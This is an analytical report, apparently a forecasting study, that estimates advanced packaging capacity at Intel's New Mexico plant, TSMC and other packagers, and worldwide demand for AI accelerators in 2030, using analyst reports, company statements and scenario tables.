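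None of these companies has announced where Intel will assemble its chips, but Intel's spending suggests Penang, Malaysia. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter, delivered in April, chief financial officer Dave Zinsner said the Malaysian expansion would help support packaging demand that customers had already committed to, with revenue starting in 2027. Penang is also closer than New Mexico is to the Korean factories that make most HBM and to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which make most of the processor dies that customers would send.

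Rio Rancho's main advantage is its location in the United States, which matters to government buyers and to companies worried about tariffs. Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services to the US government and may want at least some domestic supply. But a customer that only wants more packaging than TSMC can offer has little reason to insist on New Mexico.

### Intel's only capacity claim

Intel's only public claim about its 2.5D capacity covers the whole company. *Feeding AI is revolutionizing semiconductor manufacturing*, a fact sheet with market data from late 2024, says that Intel has three times the 2.5D capacity of all foundries. A footnote attributes the figure to Intel's own forecasting group and says it includes EMIB "converted to wafer capacity".

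Intel could support the claim with far fewer wafers than it suggests. TSMC had about 35,000 wafers per month (wpm) of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, so three times that would be at least 105,000 wpm. Intel doesn't explain its conversion, but one wafer of bridges can supply about 60 large packages, while one CoWoS wafer carries about five of similar size. If Intel counts each bridge wafer as the 12 CoWoS wafers it could replace, it would need fewer than 9,000 bridge wafers a month. It would also need enough substrates and assembly lines to use those bridges.

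Intel's shipments are better evidence of its experience. Kwon reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use standard EMIB or Foveros. Most were probably PC processors, which are much smaller and simpler than accelerators, and the total covers all of Intel's sites, not just New Mexico.

### Working back from revenue

Without a capacity figure, the best starting point is what Intel expects to earn from packaging other companies' chips. Zinsner has repeatedly raised that forecast. He first told investors to expect deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, then revenue "well north of $1 billion". By March 2026 he was saying that Intel was close to closing deals worth billions a year, according to Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Challenges TSMC’s CoWoS*. In the July edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), he described packaging as a multibillion-dollar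 annual opportunity "in the not-too-distant future".

These are statements to investors about deals that Intel had mostly not signed. Intel's revenue from all outside foundry customers, for wafers and packaging combined, was $307 million in 2025 and $293 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That is fast growth, but $3 billion a year from packaging would be more than double the second quarter's annualized total of about $1.2 billion. Jim McGregor, an analyst quoted by SemiWiki, cautioned that a company cannot create a packaging business just by deciding to run 100,000 wafers a month.

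Price is even less certain than revenue. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put EMIB packaging in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. If the EMIB figure is about $250 and represents Intel's cost, the 40% gross margin that Zinsner hopes for would mean a price of about $420. A 120 mm EMIB-T package probably costs more than the average EMIB part, and because CoWoS is scarce, Intel could charge nearly as much as TSMC. The central case uses $400, with a range of $250 to $900.

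At $400 each, $3 billion of revenue would mean 7.5 million packages a year across all of Intel's sites and contractors. Perhaps half would be accelerators, with the rest CPUs and network chips. New Mexico accounts for a third of Intel's combined investment in the New Mexico and Penang packaging sites, but its share of outside customers' work is probably smaller, because Amkor takes some and Intel is expanding Penang specifically for committed demand. A fifth seems a reasonable estimate of New Mexico's share, which gives 750,000 accelerators a year.

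### Making room for Intel's own processors

This revenue excludes Intel's own processors, so we don't need to subtract them. But they do take up space in the plant, and we need a rough idea of the plant's size to see how much room they leave.

Amkor's first phase in Arizona is a useful comparison because it also costs about $3.5 billion. Its 25,000 wpm would be enough for about 2.5 million accelerators a year at the common size of 5.5 reticles if it packaged nothing else. Intel may have gotten more capacity for its money because it converted existing buildings, but Foveros needs more precise equipment than much of Amkor's work. Rio Rancho's 2,700 employees could process a similar volume, roughly 20,000 wpm, at the seven wafers a month per worker in Amkor's federal award.

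Intel could fill a plant of that size with its own processors. Its newest server processor, Clearwater Forest, has 17 dies and 12 EMIB bridges, as many bridges as Intel's 80 mm reference package. Diamond Rapids, another server processor, also combines EMIB with Foveros. Intel's data-centre business had revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). If all of that revenue came from processors with an average price of $2,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, Intel would be selling almost 15 million a year. Packaging a sixth of them would fill Rio Rancho.

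Intel currently has spare advanced packaging capacity, according to Wccftech, and the shortage of its Xeon server processors comes mainly from a lack of wafers. But Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, calls increasing Xeon supply an immediate priority, and the company is spending heavily to make more wafers. As wafer output rises, more of Intel's own processors will need packaging, and outside customers could lose some of the spare capacity that attracted them. Packaging used for Intel's planned AI accelerator, Jaguar Shores, would still count towards the total for AI accelerators. A leaked test version has four compute dies and eight HBM positions.

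The table compares the revenue estimate with the space that Intel's own processors might leave free. The output in each case is the lower of the two.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside packaging revenue in 2030 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Price per package | $900 | $400 | $250 |
| Packages at all sites | 1.1 million | 7.5 million | 20 million |
| Share that are accelerators | 50% | 50% | 75% |
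| Share packaged in New Mexico | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Accelerators implied by revenue | 0.1 million | 0.75 million | 5 million |
| Share of plant used by Intel's own processors | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| Accelerators the plant has room for | 0.25 million | 0.8 million | 2 million |
| Estimated accelerators in 2030 | 0.1 million | 0.75 million | 2 million |

The close match in the central case is partly luck, since both methods rely on guesses about how Intel will divide its work between sites. In the low case, Intel wins little business and sends most of it to Asia. In the high case, customers want far more than Rio Rancho can package, so the plant's size limits output. Reaching 2 million would probably require Intel to move most of its own products to Vietnam and Penang.

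Intel could also expand the site. It expects to spend much more on plant and equipment in 2027 than the $20 billion or more it planned for 2026, the vast majority of it in the United States. Most of that will probably go to fabs, but new packaging lines cost far less and could start within two or three years. An announcement of new EMIB-T lines in Rio Rancho, or of a customer that insists on US assembly, would be a good reason to raise the central estimate.

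Because the plant is already open, its average monthly output in 2030 should be close to its December rate, unlike that of the Arizona plants. The central estimate is equivalent to about 7,500 wafers per month of CoWoS capacity at 5.5 reticles, all of which counts as federally supported in the narrow sense.

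## How large will TSMC's CoWoS capacity be by 2030?

TSMC will probably have about 340,000 wafers per month (wpm) of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2030, with a plausible range of 260,000 to 460,000. It has about 130,000 now. All plants outside the United States, including other companies', will together have roughly 400,000 wpm available for AI accelerators. TSMC publishes growth rates but no wafer counts, so the starting figures come from its equipment suppliers and analysts. Their forecasts stop at 2028, so the figures for 2029 and 2030 are extrapolations.

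### What TSMC and its suppliers say

The most complete series of capacity estimates comes from makers of packaging equipment, who need to know how many machines TSMC will want. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) summarises a July 2026 DIGITIMES story that reported their figures. They put capacity at more than 30,000 wafers per month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 at the end of 2026, up from an original plan of 110,000. Their figure for 2027 is a target of about 200,000, which the story treats as a minimum.

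Analysts' forecasts are similar for 2026 but vary more for 2027. In April, institutional investors expected 115,000 to 140,000 wpm at the end of 2026 and about 170,000 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry’s Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026). TechNews's *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported in July that the brokerage Mizuho had since raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 wpm. Mizuho's main reason was demand for server CPUs, so some of the extra capacity may not be used for accelerators.

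TSMC's own statements are consistent with the suppliers' series. Jun He, its head of advanced packaging, said in August that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years, TrendForce reported. Growth from about 15,000 wpm in 2023 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 is slightly more than a doubling each year.

TSMC's executives have been less consistent about how short supply is. C.C. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang's (2026) *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. He said less than a month later that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand. In mid-September, Chen reported that CoWoS was still in short supply. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report that TSMC might raise its CoWoS prices by up to 20%. TSMC has not confirmed this,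 but it would have little reason to consider an increase if it had idle lines.

### Where the figure of 260,000 comes from

Some reports have TSMC reaching about 260,000 wpm at the end of 2027, and others a year later. The earlier date comes from the same DIGITIMES story as the suppliers' figures. DIGITIMES gave the target of 200,000 and added that the market was optimistic about reaching 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, but it named nobody who held that view. The story's English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributes even the 200,000 to "market chatter".

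The later date appeared in September, when *AI封裝需求爆棚！台積電CoWoS產能傳2028年翻倍 月產能衝26萬片* (高, 2026) reported that capacity would double from about 130,000 wpm at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, citing the technology site Wccftech. AsiaAI.FYI published the same figures on the same day from a TechNews article. The two accounts probably share an origin, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither names a supplier, analyst or TSMC executive as the source.

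| Date | Capacity (wpm) | Origin | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 30,000 | Equipment makers | July 2026 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers | July 2026 |
| End of 2026 | More than 130,000 | Equipment makers | July 2026 |
| 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho | July 2026 |
| 2027 | About 170,000 | Institutional investors | April 2026 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Equipment makers | July 2026 |
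| End of 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | Unnamed market optimists | July 2026 |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | Wccftech | September 2026 |

The later date is more believable. Growing from 130,000 wpm to 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028 would add 60,000 to 70,000 wpm a year, about what TSMC added in 2026. Reaching 250,000 by the end of 2027 would require adding 120,000 in one year.

Equipment deliveries also make the faster schedule less likely. In July, suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and they need at least seven to nine months from order to shipment. Machines ordered in September 2026 would ship between April and June 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and qualify them. That is early enough to raise capacity in 2027 but leaves little time to nearly double it. Construction is less of a concern, because TSMC's contractors are working around the clock at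 almost all of its new sites, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026).

TSMC's stated growth rate fits a 2027 capacity of 200,000 wpm better than one of 250,000. The company said at its 2026 technology symposium that CoWoS capacity would grow by an average of 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. That is a 19-fold increase, so 200,000 wpm in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible because estimates for 2023 run from 13,000 to 16,000. A capacity of 250,000 would imply 13,200 in 2022, leaving little or no growth in 2023. However, TSMC may have raised its plans since the symposium, and it did not say whether it was comparing year-end capacity or annual averages.

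### How accurate earlier forecasts were

Older forecasts can be compared with what the suppliers now say happened. TweakTown's 2024 article *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* gave industry estimates for 2024 and 2025. In October 2024, TechPowerUp reported a higher forecast from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ. Around the end of 2024, Nenni gave a third set of forecasts in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry site SemiWiki.

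| Forecast | Year forecast | Forecast (wpm) | Current estimate (wpm) | Error at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweakTown | End of 2024 | 45,000–50,000 | About 35,000 | 36% too high |
| TweakTown | 2025 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 29% too low |
| MoneyDJ | 2025 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 14% too high |
| Nenni | 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | None |
| Nenni | 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 130,000 | 23% too low |
| TSMC's plan, per suppliers | End of 2026 | 110,000 | 130,000 | 15% too low |

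Forecasts made one year ahead were typically off by 15% to 30%, some too high and others too low. The only two-year forecast was too low. The forecast for 2027 has also risen, from 170,000 wpm in April 2026 to at least 200,000 in July. Analysts seem to have underestimated how long TSMC would keep expanding, which is a reason not to assume that growth will stop at the last published target.

This test is limited because the "outcomes" are suppliers' estimates, as TSMC has never published the real figures. All of these forecasts also date from a boom in which demand kept exceeding expectations, so they don't show how accurate forecasters would be in a downturn. An error of 20% to 30% over one or two years could easily grow to 40% over four.

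### Three ways to extend the series to 2030

The low case assumes that TSMC reaches 260,000 wpm at the end of 2028 and then stops adding CoWoS capacity. The central case assumes that growth keeps slowing at the rate the reported figures imply. Capacity grew by 86% in 2026, and on the reported path it will grow by 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, so each growth rate is about 60% of the one before. Continuing that pattern gives growth of 18% in 2029 and 11% in 2030.

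The high case assumes that TSMC reaches 250,000 wpm at the end of 2027, as the optimists hope. Capacity then keeps growing by 70,000 wpm a year, the increase that the suppliers' target implies for 2027, rather than by a constant percentage.

| End of year | Low: growth stops | Central: growth slows | High: recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
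| 2028 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| 2029 | 260,000 | 307,000 | 390,000 |
| 2030 | 260,000 | 340,000 | 460,000 |

CoWoS capacity cannot keep growing at a constant percentage rate through 2030. Even at 54% a year, it would rise from 200,000 wpm at the end of 2027 to 730,000 wpm three years later. Adding those 530,000 wpm would require 13 plants the size of AP8 in Tainan, at about 40,000 wpm each. TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan, but many of them will be fabs rather than packaging plants.

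#### Sites in Chiayi and Tainan

TSMC is adding plenty of packaging space, but it may not use much of it for CoWoS. The investors' estimates from April put most of the expansion in Tainan and Chiayi. But TSMC seems to have other uses for the first four of the eight phases planned at Chiayi. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a MoneyDJ report that TSMC would prioritize SoIC stacking in phases 1 and 3, make a type of multi-chip package for Apple in phase 2, and use panel-based CoPoS in phase 4.

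If TSMC keeps to that plan, new CoWoS lines in Chiayi would have to wait for later phases. In July 2026, the county government announced that a second stage of the site would add two more packaging plants, with the infrastructure complete by 2031 (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Plants can open before the whole site is finished, but the date suggests that much of this capacity will arrive close to 2030 or later.

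In the central case, TSMC would need only two more plants the size of AP8 after 2028, which it could fit into Chiayi, Tainan or another converted factory. In the high case, it would need the equivalent of eight such plants between now and the end of 2030, and would probably have to use buildings in Chiayi that it now intends for SoIC or panels.

#### Equipment and money

Equipment delivery times affect capacity in 2027 far more than in 2030. They were still about eight months in October, according to Tom's Hardware, so TSMC could order machines as late as 2029 and still use them in 2030. The high case depends more on whether suppliers can deliver enough machines to add 70,000 wpm of capacity every year. They may hesitate to expand their own factories, since they were already worried in July that TSMC's delay would set off price cutting.

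TSMC can probably afford to build the capacity in any of the three cases. 张 reported that TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and that analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with UBS forecasting $90 billion. Most of this money goes to fabs, and packaging lines are cheap by comparison.

#### The move to panels

CoWoS wafer capacity could stop growing while accelerator output continues to grow if TSMC moves to CoPoS, which uses panels instead of wafers. TSMC's CoPoS pilot line received its main equipment in February 2026, and the market expects volume production to begin in 2028 or 2029, according to TrendForce. In July, Wei said that TSMC was developing other packaging options that needed about another year to mature before volume production, according to CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026). He was probably referring at least partly to CoPoS.

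If panels arrive early, TSMC could leave CoWoS at 260,000 wpm and use its new buildings for CoPoS. The low case would then understate TSMC's output, especially for the largest packages. If panels arrive late, TSMC will have to build more CoWoS lines to meet demand. Wafer capacity is therefore harder to forecast than the number of accelerators TSMC can package.

A low case without panels would most likely come from weaker demand or a shortage of other parts. Jun He named memory and substrates as the main bottlenecks in the AI supply chain. If customers can't get enough of either, TSMC has little reason to keep adding packaging lines.

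### What TSMC's totals include

The 260,000 figure for 2028 seems to include Arizona, because 高 lists the plants there alongside Chiayi as a focus of the expansion. This hardly affects the 2028 total, since TSMC will have little or no CoWoS capacity in Arizona by then, but it could have about 10,000 wpm there by the end of 2030. The extrapolated totals cover the whole company. Subtracting Arizona's share from the central estimate of 340,000 leaves 330,000 for the rest of the world.

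None of the forecasters say whether their figures include work that TSMC contracts out to companies such as ASE. The suppliers' figures probably don't, since they describe machines that TSMC orders for its own plants. Only contracted chip-on-wafer work affects the wafer count, because the on-substrate step isn't part of it. If an analyst's total for TSMC includes that work, adding the contractor's capacity would count the same wafers twice.

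### 2.5D capacity at other companies

Wafer counts for other packaging companies are scarce, so their part of the total is much less certain than TSMC's. The best starting point for estimating the capacity of ASE, SPIL and Amkor's Asian plants is Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast that companies other than TSMC would supply 85,000 of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2026, or about 7,000 a month. The bank also expected Nvidia to take about 60% of the world's CoWoS supply. If Nvidia takes the same share of these other companies' capacity, their combined capacity is about 12,000 wpm.

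If the outside packagers grow as fast as TSMC does in the central case, they will have about 40,000 wpm of capacity in 2030. ASE and SPIL will probably account for more than half of it, because DIGITIMES expected them to pass Amkor in CoWoS-like capacity in 2027. Wang describes ASE as racing to expand in response to Amkor's alliance with TSMC. The total could reach 80,000 wpm if TSMC outsources as much chip-on-wafer work as the Korean press has reported. It could also be as low as 20,000 wpm if TSMC builds enough lines of its own to outsource less. According to 张, Wei told analysts in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

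Only part of this capacity will go to accelerators, because these companies also package server CPUs. If half does, the same share as for Amkor's plant in Arizona, accelerators will get 20,000 wpm in the central case.

Intel's plants outside the United States could add more than that. 高 cites market estimates that EMIB-T capacity across all of Intel's sites will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 wpm of CoWoS in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. If a fifth of the work takes place in New Mexico, 32,000 to 36,000 wpm of the 2028 capacity would be elsewhere, mostly in Malaysia. The revenue estimate for Intel implies a similar amount outside New Mexico, equivalent to 30,000 wpm, or about 3 million accelerators a year. But that estimate is for 2030, so the market estimates imply that Intel will grow faster.

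Customers' plans give some support to both estimates. According to *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026), TrendForce expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027 and reports that Amazon is testing EMIB. But TrendForce also expects Amazon and Microsoft to start using CoWoS-L in 2027, so neither company seems to be leaving TSMC.

The estimates for Samsung and China are the least certain. Samsung has its own 2.5D process but few large accelerator customers, so the central case assumes only 5,000 wpm. Chinese packaging companies mostly serve Chinese chip designers, whose output depends at least as much on the supply of advanced dies and HBM as on packaging. The central case assumes 20,000 wpm for them, enough to package about 2 million large accelerators a year. Both figures are placeholders, and China's true capacity could be half or twice the amount assumed here.

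### Capacity outside the United States in 2030

The table adds up the capacity that companies could use for accelerators in December 2030. Its last row uses the common package size of 5.5 reticles.

| Capacity outside the US (wpm) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 250,000 | 330,000 | 450,000 |
| ASE, SPIL and Amkor in Asia, accelerator share | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Intel | 5,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
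| Samsung and China | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 275,000 | 405,000 | 600,000 |
| Accelerators per year at that rate | 28 million | 40 million | 60 million |

TSMC accounts for about four-fifths of the central total. Doubling the estimates for every other company would raise the total by less than a fifth.

The low and high totals are less likely than the individual rows suggest, because they assume that all the companies do badly or well together. Intel, ASE and Amkor get much of their accelerator work from customers who can't get enough capacity at TSMC, so they will probably get less of this work if TSMC expands quickly and more if it expands slowly.

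In the central case, TSMC would average about 323,000 wpm over 2030, 5% below its December rate. New plants in Arizona will still be growing quickly that year, so the US share of output for the year will be lower than the US share of capacity in December.

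## How many AI accelerators will the world want in 2030?

Buyers worldwide will probably want about 40 million AI accelerators in 2030, counted as 5.5-reticle packages, with a plausible range of 20 to 65 million. Making 40 million would take packaging capacity of about 400,000 wafers per month (wpm), slightly less than the world is likely to have. Most published unit forecasts stop at 2027. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI to drive chip growth in 2027*, reports that suppliers can see orders clearly two to three years ahead and that the market is optimistic up to 2028 or 2029, so any figure for 2030 is an extrapolation.

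### Why sales don't show demand

While packaging is scarce, sales figures show how many accelerators the industry could package, which may be far fewer than customers wanted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and more than 90% of the world's HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could have bid for many more wafers, so packaging and memory probably limited production.

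Forecasts have the same problem, because analysts cap them at what TSMC can package. In December 2025, AI Gossip (2025), an account on an investor site, relayed a report that CoWoS was the main bottleneck for Google's TPUs and that Morgan Stanley expected 5 million of them in 2027. By October 2026, JPMorgan expected 9.5 million for 2027, according to TMTPost's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. The two banks may count differently, but TSMC's planned capacity also rose a lot in those ten months. Google may well have already wanted more than 5 million in December 2025.

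Orders can also overstate demand, because customers in a shortage have a reason to book more capacity than they need and give back the excess later. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* describes one such case, in which AMD and Broadcom released CoWoS-S capacity that they had booked but did not need. Nvidia was ready to take it over, so TSMC's lines stayed busy.

Companies can also buy accelerators before they can use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that have reached the customer, whether or not they are running. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) reports that North American data centres are building up large stocks of unfinished equipment because they lack power. Some of those chips will meet later needs, which would reduce later orders.

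Higher packaging prices are unlikely to end the shortage. Packaging made up about 15% of an accelerator's component cost in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the 20% price rise that TSMC is reportedly considering would add only 3% to that cost, and a smaller percentage to what the final customer pays.

### From spending to wafers

One way to estimate demand is to start with what buyers can afford. DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) puts cloud companies' capital spending at about $1.17 trillion in 2027. The best guide to growth after that is *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026), a July forecast of the data-centre chip market by the research firm Futurum. Futurum expects the market to more than double in 2026, grow by 54% in 2027 and reach $1.2 trillion in 2030, which implies growth of at most 18% a year after 2027. If capital spending grows at that rate, cloud companies will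 spend about $1.9 trillion in 2030.

Prices are harder to find. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) gives $40,000–50,000 for an Nvidia Blackwell and $10,500–15,000 for a TPU. MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange and a weak source, but Broadcom's results support the TPU figure. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, had $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue in its third quarter, 73% of it from accelerators, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI just locked in Broadcom's Q3 earnings through 2028*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the quarter. Even if all the accelerator revenue came from TPUs, their average price would be only about $15,000.

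A 5.5-reticle package will probably cost more, because it holds more silicon and memory. A packaging wafer fits sixteen Blackwells but only ten of the larger packages. Raising the price in the same proportion gives about $72,000 for a GPU and, by a similar calculation, $22,500 for a custom chip such as a TPU. JPMorgan expects custom chips to make up 56% of accelerators shipped in 2027, and at that mix the average price is about $44,000.

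The table converts the spending forecast into packages and then into wafers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending in 2030 | $1.17 trillion, growing 18% a year | $1.92 trillion |
| Their spending on accelerators | Half | $0.96 trillion |
| All buyers' spending on accelerators | Add a quarter | $1.2 trillion |
| Accelerators of 5.5 reticles | Divide by $44,000 | 27 million |
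| Packaging wafers | Divide by 10 per wafer and 98% yield | 2.8 million a year |
| Capacity needed | Divide by 12 months and 85% utilisation | 270,000 wpm |

We assume that half of the large cloud companies' spending goes to accelerators and the rest to buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers. We then add a quarter for purchases by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments. We base that quarter on JPMorgan's forecast of 26.4 million accelerators in 2027, which would cost about $740 billion at today's prices. Half of the large cloud companies' spending that year would cover only $585 billion, so other buyers would have to spend the remaining $155 billion, or about a quarter as much again.

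The result depends heavily on price. If customers paid no more for the larger packages than for today's, the average price would be about $28,000, and the same budget would buy 43 million packages. Competition could push prices down, since Futurum estimates that custom chips cost roughly 75% less than equivalent GPU systems and expects their sales to grow faster. But TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a January forecast, projects that the market for AI processors will grow by 35% a year in value and only 18% in volume, which implies that the average price will rise by about 14% a year.

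The total of $1.2 trillion is higher than the main published forecasts. Futurum's base case is $842 billion of spending on accelerators in 2030, and TechInsights expected the market to pass $800 billion, including some CPUs. Both forecasts now look low, because the accelerators JPMorgan expects in 2027 alone would cost almost as much. Forecasters have already raised their estimates once. Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* gave an earlier consensus of only $300–350 billion for 2029–2030. Futurum's most optimistic case would put accelerator spending at roughly $1.5 trillion if accelerators kept the same share of the chip market.

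### From customers' orders

The other method starts from the packaging that each customer has reserved. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the world to need 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, SemiMedia reported. A later Morgan Stanley table lists 875,000 wafers for Nvidia, 59% of the total, which implies almost 1.5 million for all customers.

| Customer | CoWoS wafers in 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
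|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 875,000 | Most of 11.6 million GPUs |
| Google | 248,000 | 9.5 million TPUs |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 wafers, including server CPUs |
| Amazon | 100,000 | Part of 5.3 million other custom chips |
| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI | No separate figure | Part of 5.3 million other custom chips |

The 2026 figures for Nvidia and Amazon come from Morgan Stanley, and the 2026 figure for Google comes from JPMorgan. AMD's figures come from Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. The unit figures for 2027 follow from JPMorgan's total, its TPU forecast and the 56% share for custom chips.

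Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon account for more than 90% of the 2026 wafers. Microsoft and Meta must therefore have small allocations, although some of the wafers listed under Google may be for Meta. An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast, reported by GMT8Press, listed a single Broadcom reservation for Google, Meta and OpenAI.

AMD's fourfold increase is partly for its Venice server CPU, so it overstates AMD's growth in accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also expects AMD to gain share in 2027 because AI agents need more processors. Digital Citizen puts AMD's 530,000 wafers at about 20% of world demand, which implies a total of about 2.65 million wafers in 2027.

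Supply will probably still fall short of that total. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wpm during 2027, it can process just under 2 million wafers that year, and other companies would have to supply more than 650,000. In 2026, Morgan Stanley expected Amkor and ASE to supply 195,000 to Nvidia and Amazon, their two largest customers in its table. In April, the bank had judged that 160,000–170,000 wpm at TSMC would meet demand in 2027, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*, but new orders made that estimate too low within a few months.

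Unit forecasts for 2027 mostly agree. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) expects 26 million high-end cloud accelerators, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. JPMorgan expects 26.4 million. CFi.CN's *AI智能體引爆CPU存储需求 2027年加速器出货量大幅上调* (2026) reports a much higher forecast of 34.5 million from an unnamed institution, which had just raised it by 19%. That count may be broader, since the same institution expects 5 million Chinese accelerators. DIGITIMES also forecasts 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, which implies between five and six accelerators per server. This is plausible because servers usually hold four or eight.

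At 12 packages per wafer, JPMorgan's 26.4 million accelerators would need about 2.2 million wafers. That is 85% of the 2.65 million wafers that AMD's share implies, which leaves a plausible 15% for server CPUs and other products. The 2.2 million wafers are equivalent to 22 million accelerators in packages of 5.5 reticles.

The next table extends this to 2030. It assumes total growth of about 18% a year, as in the spending estimate, and faster growth for custom chips than for GPUs, based on Futurum's forecast.

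| Customer group | Packages in 2027 (millions) | Equivalent at 5.5 reticles (millions) | Assumed annual growth | 2030, at 5.5 reticles (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 11.6 | 9.7 | 12% | 14 |
| Google | 9.5 | 7.9 | 23% | 15 |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others | 5.3 | 4.4 | 23% | 8 |
| Total | 26.4 | 22 | 18% | 37 |

The split between customers is much less certain than the total. For example, Meta could buy TPUs instead of making more of its own chips without changing how much packaging the world needs.

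A slowdown to 18% would be abrupt, because the wafer figures imply growth of more than 80% in 2027. If growth instead slows gradually, in the same pattern as the central projection for TSMC's capacity, demand reaches 51 million in 2030.

The customer method therefore gives 37 to 51 million, compared with 27 million from the spending method. Most of the difference between 27 and 37 million comes from their price assumptions. The spending method assumes that larger packages cost proportionally more, while the customer method implies that buyers can afford them at close to today's prices.

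### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that chipmakers could supply the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s for AI training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. These figures measure computing power rather than the number of packages. For instance, the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

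Epoch AI assumed in its projection that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with CoWoS and HBM. At the time, TSMC planned to expand its packaging by 60% a year through 2026. Its CoWoS capacity has grown by more than 90% a year since the end of 2024, near the top of the projected range.

Computing power has grown faster still, because each chip has also improved. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million around the start of 2028. The comparison with the 2024 projection is loose, because that projection covered only chips for training and the newer figures cover all uses, but supply is clearly above the central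 projection.

Sustaining growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2030 would require far more packaging than anyone plans. On TSMC's roadmap, the number of compute transistors per packaging wafer rises about sixfold in five years, or 43% a year. To make up the difference, the number of wafers would have to grow by 75% a year, reaching more than 1.1 million wafers per month in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that existing trends could feasibly continue until then, but named investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

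### What could reduce demand

Power is the most serious limit. In 2024, Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts of data centre power for each H100. At that rate, 40 million new accelerators would need 68 gigawatts, and packages of 5.5 reticles will draw considerably more than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. At the same share in 2030, the country would have to find at least 49 gigawatts in one year. It added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year during the gas-building boom of 2000 to 2010. Buyers may want more chips than they can power, but they will not keep buying them. DIGITIMES expects pressure from power shortages and regulation to show in 2028.

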